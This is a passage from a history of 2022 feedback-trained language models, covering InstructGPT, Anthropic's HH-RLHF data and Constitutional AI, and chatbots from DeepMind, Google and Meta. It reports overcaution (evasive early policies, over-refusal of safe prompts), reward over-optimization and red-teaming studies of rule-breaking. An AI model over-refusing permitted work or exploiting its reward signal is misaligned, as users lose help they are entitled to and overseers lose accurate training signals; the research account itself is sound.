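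The small model won even though the large GPT-3 was more capable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, GPT-3 was right 78% of the time and the small model 55%. GPT-3 was also much better at translating French. But it often failed to show its abilities when given a plain instruction.

The clearest evidence that InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 comes from tasks where the output should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of these cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The results on TruthfulQA are less certain. An automatic grader marked 69% of the largest InstructGPT's answers as true and informative, compared with 25% of GPT-3's. Human graders found much smaller gains, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the test's creators in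 their acknowledgements for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the improvement.

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be. The researchers had the 175-billion-parameter versions of both models finish sentences, many of them offensive, and scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an automatic tool. Without further instructions, InstructGPT scored 0.234 and GPT-3 0.231. When asked for polite and respectful text, InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 0.233. When asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 0.285. InstructGPT followed both kinds of instruction better. It did not improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias.

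### The cost in benchmark scores

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they worried that developers would avoid a method that made their models less capable. They reduced the loss by returning to pretraining text during reinforcement learning. For each batch, they computed the usual PPO update and a second update that trained the model to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original data. The combined objective, which training maximizes, is

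average of (score − KL penalty) + γ × average of log π(text)

The second average, over passages of pretraining text, is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every rollout. They gave the name InstructGPT to the models trained with this mixture. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contains no worked examples:

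| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with simple calculations | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The mixture recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, and it raised the model's score above GPT-3's on HellaSwag. It recovered very little on DROP. But with a few worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP, compared with 35.3 for GPT-3. The model could therefore still do most of what the test requires, but it needed examples.

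Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. On the smallest model, the researchers raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The scores probably stayed low because the penalty applies only to the policy's outputs on customers' prompts, few of which resemble these tests. Mixing in pretraining text barely affected labelers' preferences, but it carries a risk because the text may contain behavior that the rest of the training is meant to remove.

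### Limits, and whose preferences the model learned

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts", possibly because prompts with false premises were rare in the training data. When they asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Labelers had been instructed to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedged answers in general.

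Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was perhaps that, in most cases, it did what the user asked even if the result could cause harm. They also acknowledged that making a model better at following instructions makes it easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation.

OpenAI's researchers were also frank about whose preferences the model had learned. Labelers made the choices, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees. Those customers' interests could differ from those of their own users. A company might, for example, want a model that keeps people on its site for as long as possible. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person label each comparison, so the data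 rarely showed where labelers disagreed. They suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority, the views of labelers from that group might deserve more weight than the average. They claimed only to have aligned a model with one group for one application, and did not argue that this was the right group.

### Which model were customers using?

In its January announcement, OpenAI described how it had trained InstructGPT with RLHF and said the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. In a footnote, it explained that the API versions used the same human feedback data as the models in the paper, but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later. Without the footnote, readers could easily conclude that customers were getting the models from the paper.

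OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and its successor, text-davinci-002, with a method called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". Labelers rated outputs from 1 to 7, and OpenAI fine-tuned a model on the outputs rated 7 and on answers written by people. This involved no reinforcement learning, though many researchers thought text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model.

One prominent example of the mistake came from Conjecture, an AI safety company. On November 8, 2022, it published a post now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about text-davinci-002. Mode collapse is when a model becomes extremely confident in one output even when many others would do. The original title attributed the problem to RLHF. After several sources told the author that OpenAI had not trained the model that way, the author shortened the title, added a correction, and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever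 the text attributes the model's training to RLHF. The author could not remember exactly how the assumption had come to seem certain. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, on the forum LessWrong, the author reflected on how easy it is to "promote an attractive hypothesis to the status of decisive fact".

OpenAI then published an index of its models. A commenter on the LessWrong post reported that it listed FeedME as the training method for text-davinci-002 and PPO for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released at the end of November, days before ChatGPT. OpenAI's later documentation, which a blog reposted as *OpenAI models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), draws the same distinction, describing text-davinci-002 as similar in capability to text-davinci-003 but "trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning".

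With both models available, other researchers at Conjecture tested the original explanation. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, they report that the earlier results did not reproduce in text-davinci-003 and that the collapse was more pronounced in text-davinci-002. This is evidence against reinforcement learning being the special cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate the training method because OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data.

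The mix-up affects both the study of mode collapse and the history of RLHF. Experiments on text-davinci-002 cannot show what reinforcement learning does to a model, and OpenAI's main text models were not yet trained directly with reinforcement learning in January 2022. It may have influenced them indirectly, because FeedME used top-rated outputs from all of OpenAI's models, and some of those models may have been trained with PPO.

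### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI published many details of its method. Ouyang and colleagues give the objective, the main training settings and the sizes of the datasets. The paper's online repository, *following-instructions-human-feedback*, contains a description of the models, samples of their output on public benchmarks, and the labeling instructions. Nakano and colleagues released 19,578 comparisons from WebGPT, nearly all they had collected.

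OpenAI did not release InstructGPT's weights or the answers and rankings used to train it. Discussing models in general, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that once a model is open, its developer can do little to prevent harmful uses, but if only a few organizations have access, most people are shut out. An API lets the developer monitor use and block abusers, but it reduces transparency and concentrates power.

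Outsiders therefore knew the method but lacked most of what it required. They needed a strong base model, software that could run PPO on it, and people to write and rank answers. The WebGPT comparisons were a start, but they covered mainly one kind of question and, at ten minutes each, had taken about 3,300 hours to produce. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons improved their reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the model's size added only about 0.4%. Later in 2022, open-source groups, including CarperAI, set out to provide what was missing.

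## Anthropic's dialogue assistant and its public preference data

Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, built its assistant around conversation from the start. It published a first paper in December 2021, the same month as WebGPT, and a second in April 2022, for which it trained a dialogue assistant with RLHF. It also released the preference comparisons used to train that assistant, which OpenAI had not done for InstructGPT.

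### An assistant made from a prompt

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, set the goal of an AI that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the user's task concisely, asks for details it needs, and suggests another approach if a request is ill-informed, such as building a website in assembly language. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It must also be honest about its own abilities, not just imitate a humble expert. A harmless one avoids offensive text, refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and is careful when its advice could have serious consequences.

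The researchers chose these words because they are simple and memorable. They acknowledged that the words are also ambiguous and can conflict, since helping a user may harm someone else.

Anthropic's first assistant was a base model with a prompt, and it needed no further training. Two researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. When given this text before a user's message, a base model continued the pattern and answered as the assistant would. The models often avoided harmful behavior, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. Small models wrote worse Python code with the prompt, which seemed to confuse them, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote slightly better code.

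A prompt this long uses computation on every reply and fills most of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at once. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would avoid that, but it teaches something different. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a model expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list learns that texts tend to start at 1. Askell and colleagues wanted the first effect without the prompt, and called their method context distillation. It minimizes

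loss = KL( p_0(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is other text, p_0 is the original model and p_θ is the new model being trained. The original model reads C followed by X and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in X. The new model reads only X and is trained to match those probabilities. To save space, the researchers stored the 50 most probable tokens at each position and combined the rest into a 51st category. In tests, people preferred the model with the full prompt to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation reduced quality only slightly.

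### When comparisons beat imitation

Askell and colleagues also tested when learning from preference comparisons works better than imitation. On each of several datasets, they trained one model to imitate the good outputs and another to score good outputs above bad ones, and checked how well each ranked new outputs. Where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries, the scoring model did much better, and its advantage often grew with model size. Where an output is simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests, the two did about equally well. Most requests to an assistant have better and worse answers rather than a single right one, so the result was encouraging for RLHF, though the experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

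Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers first trained their reward models on about 8.3 million pairs of texts from public websites. Most came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers, and others from Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. The researchers called this stage preference model pretraining, because "preference model" is Anthropic's term for a reward model. It made large models more accurate when they were later trained on only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons for a particular task.

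Surprisingly, discarding the rankings worked better. The model learned to match answer A with the label "good" and answer B with the label "bad", instead of learning that A beats B. With 500 comparisons for the final task, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points over pretraining on the rankings. The researchers suspected that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order that it then has to unlearn for a new task.

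### Comparisons inside a conversation

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) added reinforcement learning in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Workers typed messages in a chat window, and the model gave two replies at each turn. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

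The workers had two tasks. For helpfulness, they asked for help with anything that can be done in text, such as answering a question or editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For red teaming, they deliberately tried to make the model misbehave, for example by using toxic language or helping with a bank robbery, and picked the *more* harmful reply. The researchers wanted to explore the model's weaknesses thoroughly, but having workers pick the more harmful reply later caused problems.

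Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, whereas OpenAI gave its labelers detailed instructions. Anthropic hoped that varied data would make up for less checking. It recruited workers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and chose whom to keep by how well they wrote rather than by how often they agreed with the researchers. When the researchers reviewed the Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful, but few checked facts, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

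Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each policy started as a context-distilled model, with no supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. The largest reward model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion at OpenAI. PPO training used 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and 369,000 that a language model wrote in the same style. The KL penalty was tiny, rarely taking more than 0.1 off the reward, because its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

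### Weekly retraining

Christiano and colleagues had found in Pong that people need to keep comparing behavior as the policy changes. Anthropic collected comparisons this way for a language model for about five weeks. Roughly once a week, it gave workers its latest policies, added their new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. It kept several versions in use at once because reinforcement learning makes a single policy's replies less varied.

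The researchers tested whether newer data improved the model because it was fresh or only because there was more of it. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One set came entirely from the first stage of the project. The other drew equally on the first stage, a stage in which a reward model picked the best of several replies, and the weekly retraining. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

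The comparisons also became harder to predict as the replies improved. The final reward model predicted the workers' choices in 74% of comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

### Scores, win rates and Elo

To compare two models, workers chatted with both at once and picked a reply at each turn. The researchers converted the win rates to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units:

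win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−score gap)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Elo gap / 400))

If one model's replies score 1 point higher than another's, its expected win rate is 73%, equivalent to a gap of 174 Elo points. A gap of 100 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of 64%.

By this measure, workers preferred the models trained with RLHF to the context-distilled ones, and preferred those retrained weekly most of all. RLHF improved both helpfulness and harmlessness much more than increasing model size did.

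However, the reward model predicted bigger gains than workers reported. Much of the difference arose because, during training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the tests the models being compared had also written the earlier replies. Adding score gaps together may also overstate a model's advantage. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, the formula gives A a 98% chance of beating C, but Bai and colleagues expected the real rate to be lower.

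Anthropic's researchers also hired professional writers to compose good answers and had workers compare these with the models' replies. Workers preferred the helpful and harmless assistant's replies to the writers' answers 56% of the time, and those of a version trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. The researchers advised caution about these results because many of the writers' questions were easy and not very realistic. When they themselves asked the assistant whether five is greater than seven, it said yes and defended the answer.

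### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. One would expect this if red-teaming conversations contain many requests like the one about the bank robbery, where the reply with the better plan is both more helpful and more harmful.

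Reward models trained on both kinds of comparison learned to tell the situations apart, and larger ones did so more easily. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest.

Reinforcement learning made the conflict visible to users. Early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to people who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness while helpfulness still had room to improve. A model can score well on a red-teaming prompt by recognizing it and replying with something like "I can't answer that," which is much easier to learn than giving helpful answers.

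The red-teaming task made this worse because workers chose the more harmful reply to continue each conversation. Conversations therefore tended to deteriorate, and the data contained few examples of a good response late in a difficult exchange. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the person out of a harmful plan. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning reduced the problem. They advised others to have red-teaming workers choose the better reply.

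### Benchmarks and model size

Anthropic's large models did not show the "alignment tax" that worried OpenAI. On standard tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion, RLHF lowered the scores of small models. It raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and left them about the same when the prompt included some. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. RLHF also helped large models that had trained on code write better Python, though including a few coding examples in the prompt helped slightly more. Bai and colleagues placed the change from harm to benefit at about 10 billion parameters and warned that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

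Size can't be the whole explanation, because PPO alone had lowered the scores of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, including on HellaSwag, where Anthropic's large models improved. The companies used different base models, feedback and question formats, any of which could have contributed to the difference. Anthropic did not run the reading and translation tests on which OpenAI's model had declined most. Its claim that alignment has "essentially no cost to performance" is therefore well supported for the tests it ran, but not for everything a language model can do.

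### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

For much of training, the reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The researchers explained this by considering a policy that has moved a small distance ε from the start. Nobody had optimized the starting policy for this reward, so a small move in the right direction raises the reward in proportion to ε. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum there and grows in proportion to ε² nearby. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL, and doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

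The lines for models of different sizes were roughly parallel. Bai and colleagues suggested that developers might predict a large model's performance after RLHF from its starting score and a small model's training run. They also guessed that along the straight part of the line, training might only select among things the model could already do, rather than teach it new skills.

The reward in these plots is the reward model's score, not a human judgment. To see how far to trust it, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one and scored its replies with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other one did. The two reward models could share the same mistakes, so this test probably understates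 the problem. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues later used the same square root in their formula for over-optimization.

### The hh-rlhf dataset

Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons in an online repository called hh-rlhf alongside the paper, and added the harmlessness comparisons later. It released no model weights and chose not to release its assistant, Claude, in 2022. Bai and colleagues thought that people could use language models to do harm but saw no such danger in preference data. They argued that safety research needs shared data so that others can check the results, and that companies should keep such data separate from their commercial data.

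The comparisons come from the three stages of the project:

| Stage | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best of several replies, usually 16, according to a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, retrained about weekly | 22,000 | None |

Each record contains a conversation with two final replies, labeled "chosen" and "rejected". In the harmlessness data, workers picked the more harmful reply, so "chosen" marks the one they did not pick. The repository also includes conversations from a separate Anthropic study of red teaming.

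The data has an MIT license, according to AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, an entry in an Indian government catalogue of datasets. This license allows almost any use, including commercial use. Anthropic says it intends the data for research, especially on making models less harmful, and warns that the conversations include discriminatory language and discussions of abuse, violence and self-harm.

### Faults in the data

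The labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, when chance alone would produce 50%. The comparable figure in OpenAI's work on summaries was 77%. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 comparisons that were probably harder than average, so it may overstate the noise.

A more serious fault is that many of the "harmless" replies are bad. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the chosen replies in the harmlessness data for *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed in some way, for instance by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. The researchers labeled the replies themselves, each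 only once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but good refusals would remain a small minority even if many of the labels were wrong.

They also trained three older language models on the data. A version of GPT-2 trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused almost nothing. A version trained on the full dataset refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. Its refusal rate for safe prompts varied greatly with the group mentioned, and was 92% for those that contained "African American" and 20% for those that contained "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming conversations than in the helpful ones, so a model can learn to associate the words themselves with harm. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed conversations whose prompts contained such words, refusals of safe prompts fell in two of the three models.

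These experiments have limits. The test treated phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so it also counted confused replies. The largest of the three models had 2.8 billion parameters, and Anthropic had found that larger models were better at learning from both kinds of comparison at once. But the pattern fits the data, and Anthropic's own early policies had also been too cautious.

### Why open groups used it anyway

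Few other public preference datasets existed in 2022. OpenAI's public comparisons covered only summaries and WebGPT's answers. Anthropic's dataset was nearly twice the size of those two sets combined and covered open-ended conversation. A group with a base model but no money for labelers could use Anthropic's pairs to train a reward model, or fine-tune the base model on the preferred replies.

By late 2024, according to Chehbouni and colleagues, researchers had cited the paper more than 1,000 times and developers had trained more than 200 models on the data. In a sample of 100 prominent papers that cite it, fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to benchmark new ways of learning from preferences, or cited the paper as background. This use probably strengthened the dataset's position as a benchmark, because a new method is easier to compare with older ones on the same data.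 Software also made the dataset convenient to use. PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset* documents a ready-made loader for a cleaned-up copy of the helpfulness comparisons.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic soon moved away from human judgments of harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) reported that the company's earlier assistant had become evasive because workers rewarded evasive replies. The paper's new method replaced the workers' harmlessness judgments with those of a language model, guided by a short list of written principles called a constitution. One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". People still supplied all the helpfulness comparisons.

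The first stage is supervised. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-teaming prompt, usually badly. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then have the model criticize its answer according to one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and rewrite it. The new answer advises against getting into the network because it would invade the neighbor's privacy. The researchers did this four times for each of 182,831 red-teaming prompts, then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers and on helpful answers to ordinary requests. People wrote 42,496 of the red-teaming prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.

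The second stage is RLHF, except that a model, not a person, compares the replies to red-teaming prompts. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each prompt. Another model reads the conversation, a principle and both replies, marked A and B, and assigns a probability to each letter. Those probabilities become the label, so a comparison can count as 70% for A and 30% for B. This worked much better than recording only the winner. The researchers mixed these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mix, and ran reinforcement learning as before. They call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

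In some runs, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. The probabilities it assigned were then close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to write more extreme replies. To prevent this, the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Workers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than the RLHF assistants at the same level of helpfulness, and the new assistants were "virtually never evasive". However, the comparison favored the new method because the test instructions told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, and the RLHF assistants had learned from judgments collected before that instruction existed. Bai and colleagues did not collect new human harmlessness comparisons under the new instructions. Doing so might have narrowed the gap. They showed that a model's labels can work better than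 Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming data, but not that such labels work better than careful human ones.

The method had its own form of over-optimization. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases to its answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Its criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate, and large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without criticizing them first. Using more principles made the revised answers more varied but no less harmful.

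The researchers had chosen their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way and wanted a wider group of people to redo them. They published the list, which anyone could read and dispute. They saw this as an advantage over relying on tens of thousands of comparisons, because nobody can read that many and work out what a model will learn from them.

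## Chatbots from DeepMind, Google and Meta in 2022

RLHF was only one way companies used human feedback to improve chatbots in 2022. Google used people's ratings to filter and rank replies, and Meta had people correct replies. DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company, did use reinforcement learning, but with an algorithm other than PPO and extra human judgments about evidence and rules.

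### LaMDA: ratings without reinforcement learning

In January, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a Google chatbot with 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to it, and others judged each reply separately instead of comparing two. They marked whether the reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting, and whether it broke any of Google's safety objectives. Sense alone is a poor target, because a bot can score 70% on it with only two replies, "Ok" to statements and "I don't know" to questions.

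The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings as well as to write replies. It writes several candidates, discards any that it rates as too unsafe, and sends the user the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

This is best-of-n selection with predicted ratings in place of a reward model. The researchers also used the predicted ratings to pick 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of existing conversation, then fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate them. LaMDA therefore learned from text that already existed, whereas a model trained with PPO learns from the scores of its own new outputs.

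LaMDA also learned to check facts by imitating workers, who looked up its claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator, then rewrote its replies. In one example, its first draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, LaMDA replaced this with a sourced remark about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement. In tests, known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world, a considerably lower share than for people with the same tools.

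### GopherCite: answers with quotations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, March 2022) presented DeepMind's GopherCite, which answers single questions. It passes the question to Google Search and writes a claim followed by a quotation from one of the results. While it writes the quotation, software allows only text that matches the source word for word. The quotation is therefore always genuine, but it may not support the claim, so people judged whether it did.

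To make GopherCite, the researchers fine-tuned the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on its own answers instead of answers written by people. They showed Gopher a few examples, had it produce tens of thousands of answers, and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 that people rated highly. They then trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons and ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using advantage actor-critic (A2C), an algorithm that predates PPO. Like PPO, A2C uses a value function, but it does not limit how far a token's probability can move in one batch.

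People judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and for 67% of a set from "Explain Like I'm Five". The 80% came from using the reward model to choose the best of 64 answers by a model trained without reinforcement learning. The same method gave 75% with the reinforcement-learning model, although that model did better when each gave only one answer, at 61% against 50%. WebGPT had shown a similar pattern. Each test had only about 120 questions, so the gap between 75% and 80% could be chance. When GopherCite answered "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, the rates for the rest rose above 90% for the Google questions and above 80% for the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions.

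GopherCite's answers could be supported by a quote and still be false. On TruthfulQA, people rated 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that it would have found little to quote in support of a truthful answer, because few web pages state that the drink doesn't make people grow wings.

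### Sparrow and its 23 rules

In September, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) extended this work to conversation. Its assistant, Sparrow, used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Anthropic had mostly let workers decide what counted as harmful, whereas DeepMind wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Other rules barred Sparrow from claiming to have a body or feelings, endorsing conspiracy theories or repeating itself. The researchers drew most of the rules about harm from earlier studies, because their model seldom produced harmful text unless provoked.

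Each tester saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then judged whether Sparrow had. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations and trained a rule model on the testers' judgments. Given a conversation and the text of one rule, the model estimates the probability that Sparrow followed the rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all 23 rules.

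To see whether specific rules helped, the researchers had testers try to make the chatbot break a specific rule in about 540 conversations and a general ban on harmful statements in about 540 others. Judges agreed more about violations of the specific rules (0.53 against 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Given a rule-breaking conversation and a compliant one, a model trained on the separate rules identified the rule-breaking one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only to label conversations safe or unsafe. But at least 19 of the conversations from the general attacks contained kinds of harm that no specific rule covered.

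Other workers compared possible replies, some with evidence from a web search and some without, and DeepMind trained a preference reward model on their choices. In use, Sparrow writes eight replies, four of them based on search results, and sends the one with the highest value of

σ(preference score − average preference score) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here each p is the probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The formula is lenient. With 23 rules, a reply that almost certainly breaks one (p = 0.01) and follows the rest loses only 18% of its total score. If its preference score is one point above average, its total is 0.60, higher than the 0.50 of an average reply that breaks no rules.

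During reinforcement learning, which again used A2C, the reward combined the preference score with the average rule score and subtracted a small penalty for length. Sparrow also wrote the user's messages, so that it could train on conversations of up to 12 messages. The conversations started from forum questions, testers' conversations and hostile questions that a language model had written. To save memory, the policy, value function, reference model and reward models shared the lower 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, which stayed frozen.

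In the final tests, which covered 18 of the rules, testers got Sparrow to break the rule they were attacking in 8% of conversations, a large improvement over Chinchilla with only a prompt. But at that rate, a user of a public product who made ten independent attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. Training did not improve Sparrow's results on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that Sparrow too easily found web pages to support such replies, and that they had too little data on these rules, which they had limited to protect testers' well-being. When they rewarded preference alone, people liked the replies much more but could break the rules more easily, the same conflict Anthropic had found.

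When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, people judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning contributed only a little to this result, since Chinchilla reached 70% with a prompt and the ability to choose when to search, and a supervised fine-tuned version reached 76% with best-of-eight selection. The researchers also checked the facts in 100 ordinary conversations themselves and found about 80% of Sparrow's factual replies true or mostly true.

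After reinforcement learning, Sparrow said "I don't know" less often on test questions that lacked enough information to answer, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 65%. Its wrong guesses tended to follow stereotypes. The rules could not catch this bias because a single guess did not have to break a rule, and the pattern appeared only across many answers.

### BlenderBot 3: a public experiment

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on August 5. The chatbot is based on OPT-175B, Meta's own base model (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). It decides whether to search the web, and if it does, it writes a query and picks a passage from the results before replying. It also stores facts that users mention about themselves.

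Before the launch, crowdworkers had talked to earlier bots and marked each reply as good or bad. For a bad reply, they identified the step that had failed and wrote a better query, passage or answer. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter predecessor, fine-tuning on these corrections raised the share of good replies from 33% to 42%. Using only the good and bad marks to choose among several replies raised it to 36%. The researchers therefore trained BlenderBot 3 on the corrections, along with many public datasets. It learned by imitation, much as the "self-feeding" chatbot had in 2019.

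In the same experiment, adding a method called Director to the corrections worked best, with 47% good replies. Director gives a language model a second output that estimates, at each word, whether the text is turning into a good or a bad reply. The model then chooses words that are both probable and likely to lead to a good reply. Like RLHF, Director learns from approval and disapproval, but it trains directly on text that people have labeled, whereas PPO trains on new outputs scored only by a reward model.

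Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), gives the impression that the public bot already used Director, but Shuster and colleagues state that it did not. The announcement also says that Director did better than "reward-based learning" in tests, although the researchers' comparison for BlenderBot 3 does not include PPO.

Visitors could mark each message with a thumbs up or down and say what was wrong with it. After a thumbs down, the bot apologized and sometimes asked what it should have said. It did not learn during a conversation, because Meta planned to train later versions on the feedback in large batches. Early users liked 4% of the largest model's messages and disliked about 3%, which matches the MIT researchers' experience that people seldom vote. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' own messages to be bad, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. In a simulation where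 half the users were trolls, ordinary training produced an error rate of 31%, and methods that considered each user's whole record reduced it to 12%. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports that a successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from the public feedback and that people preferred it to the original.

The press found the bot's faults within days. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the bot expressed uncertainty about whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and repeated stereotypes about Jews. *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (Meyer, 2022) called it "occasionally anti-Semitic". Language Log's *Eliza reborn?* (2022) compared it to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and quoted a chatbot developer who suspected that its odd replies were "mostly just stupid".

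Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that public tests were necessary to build robust systems. She said people had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, which is fewer than 300. The true number was probably higher, because only a quarter of participants gave any feedback, but even a small fraction was enough to produce damaging headlines.

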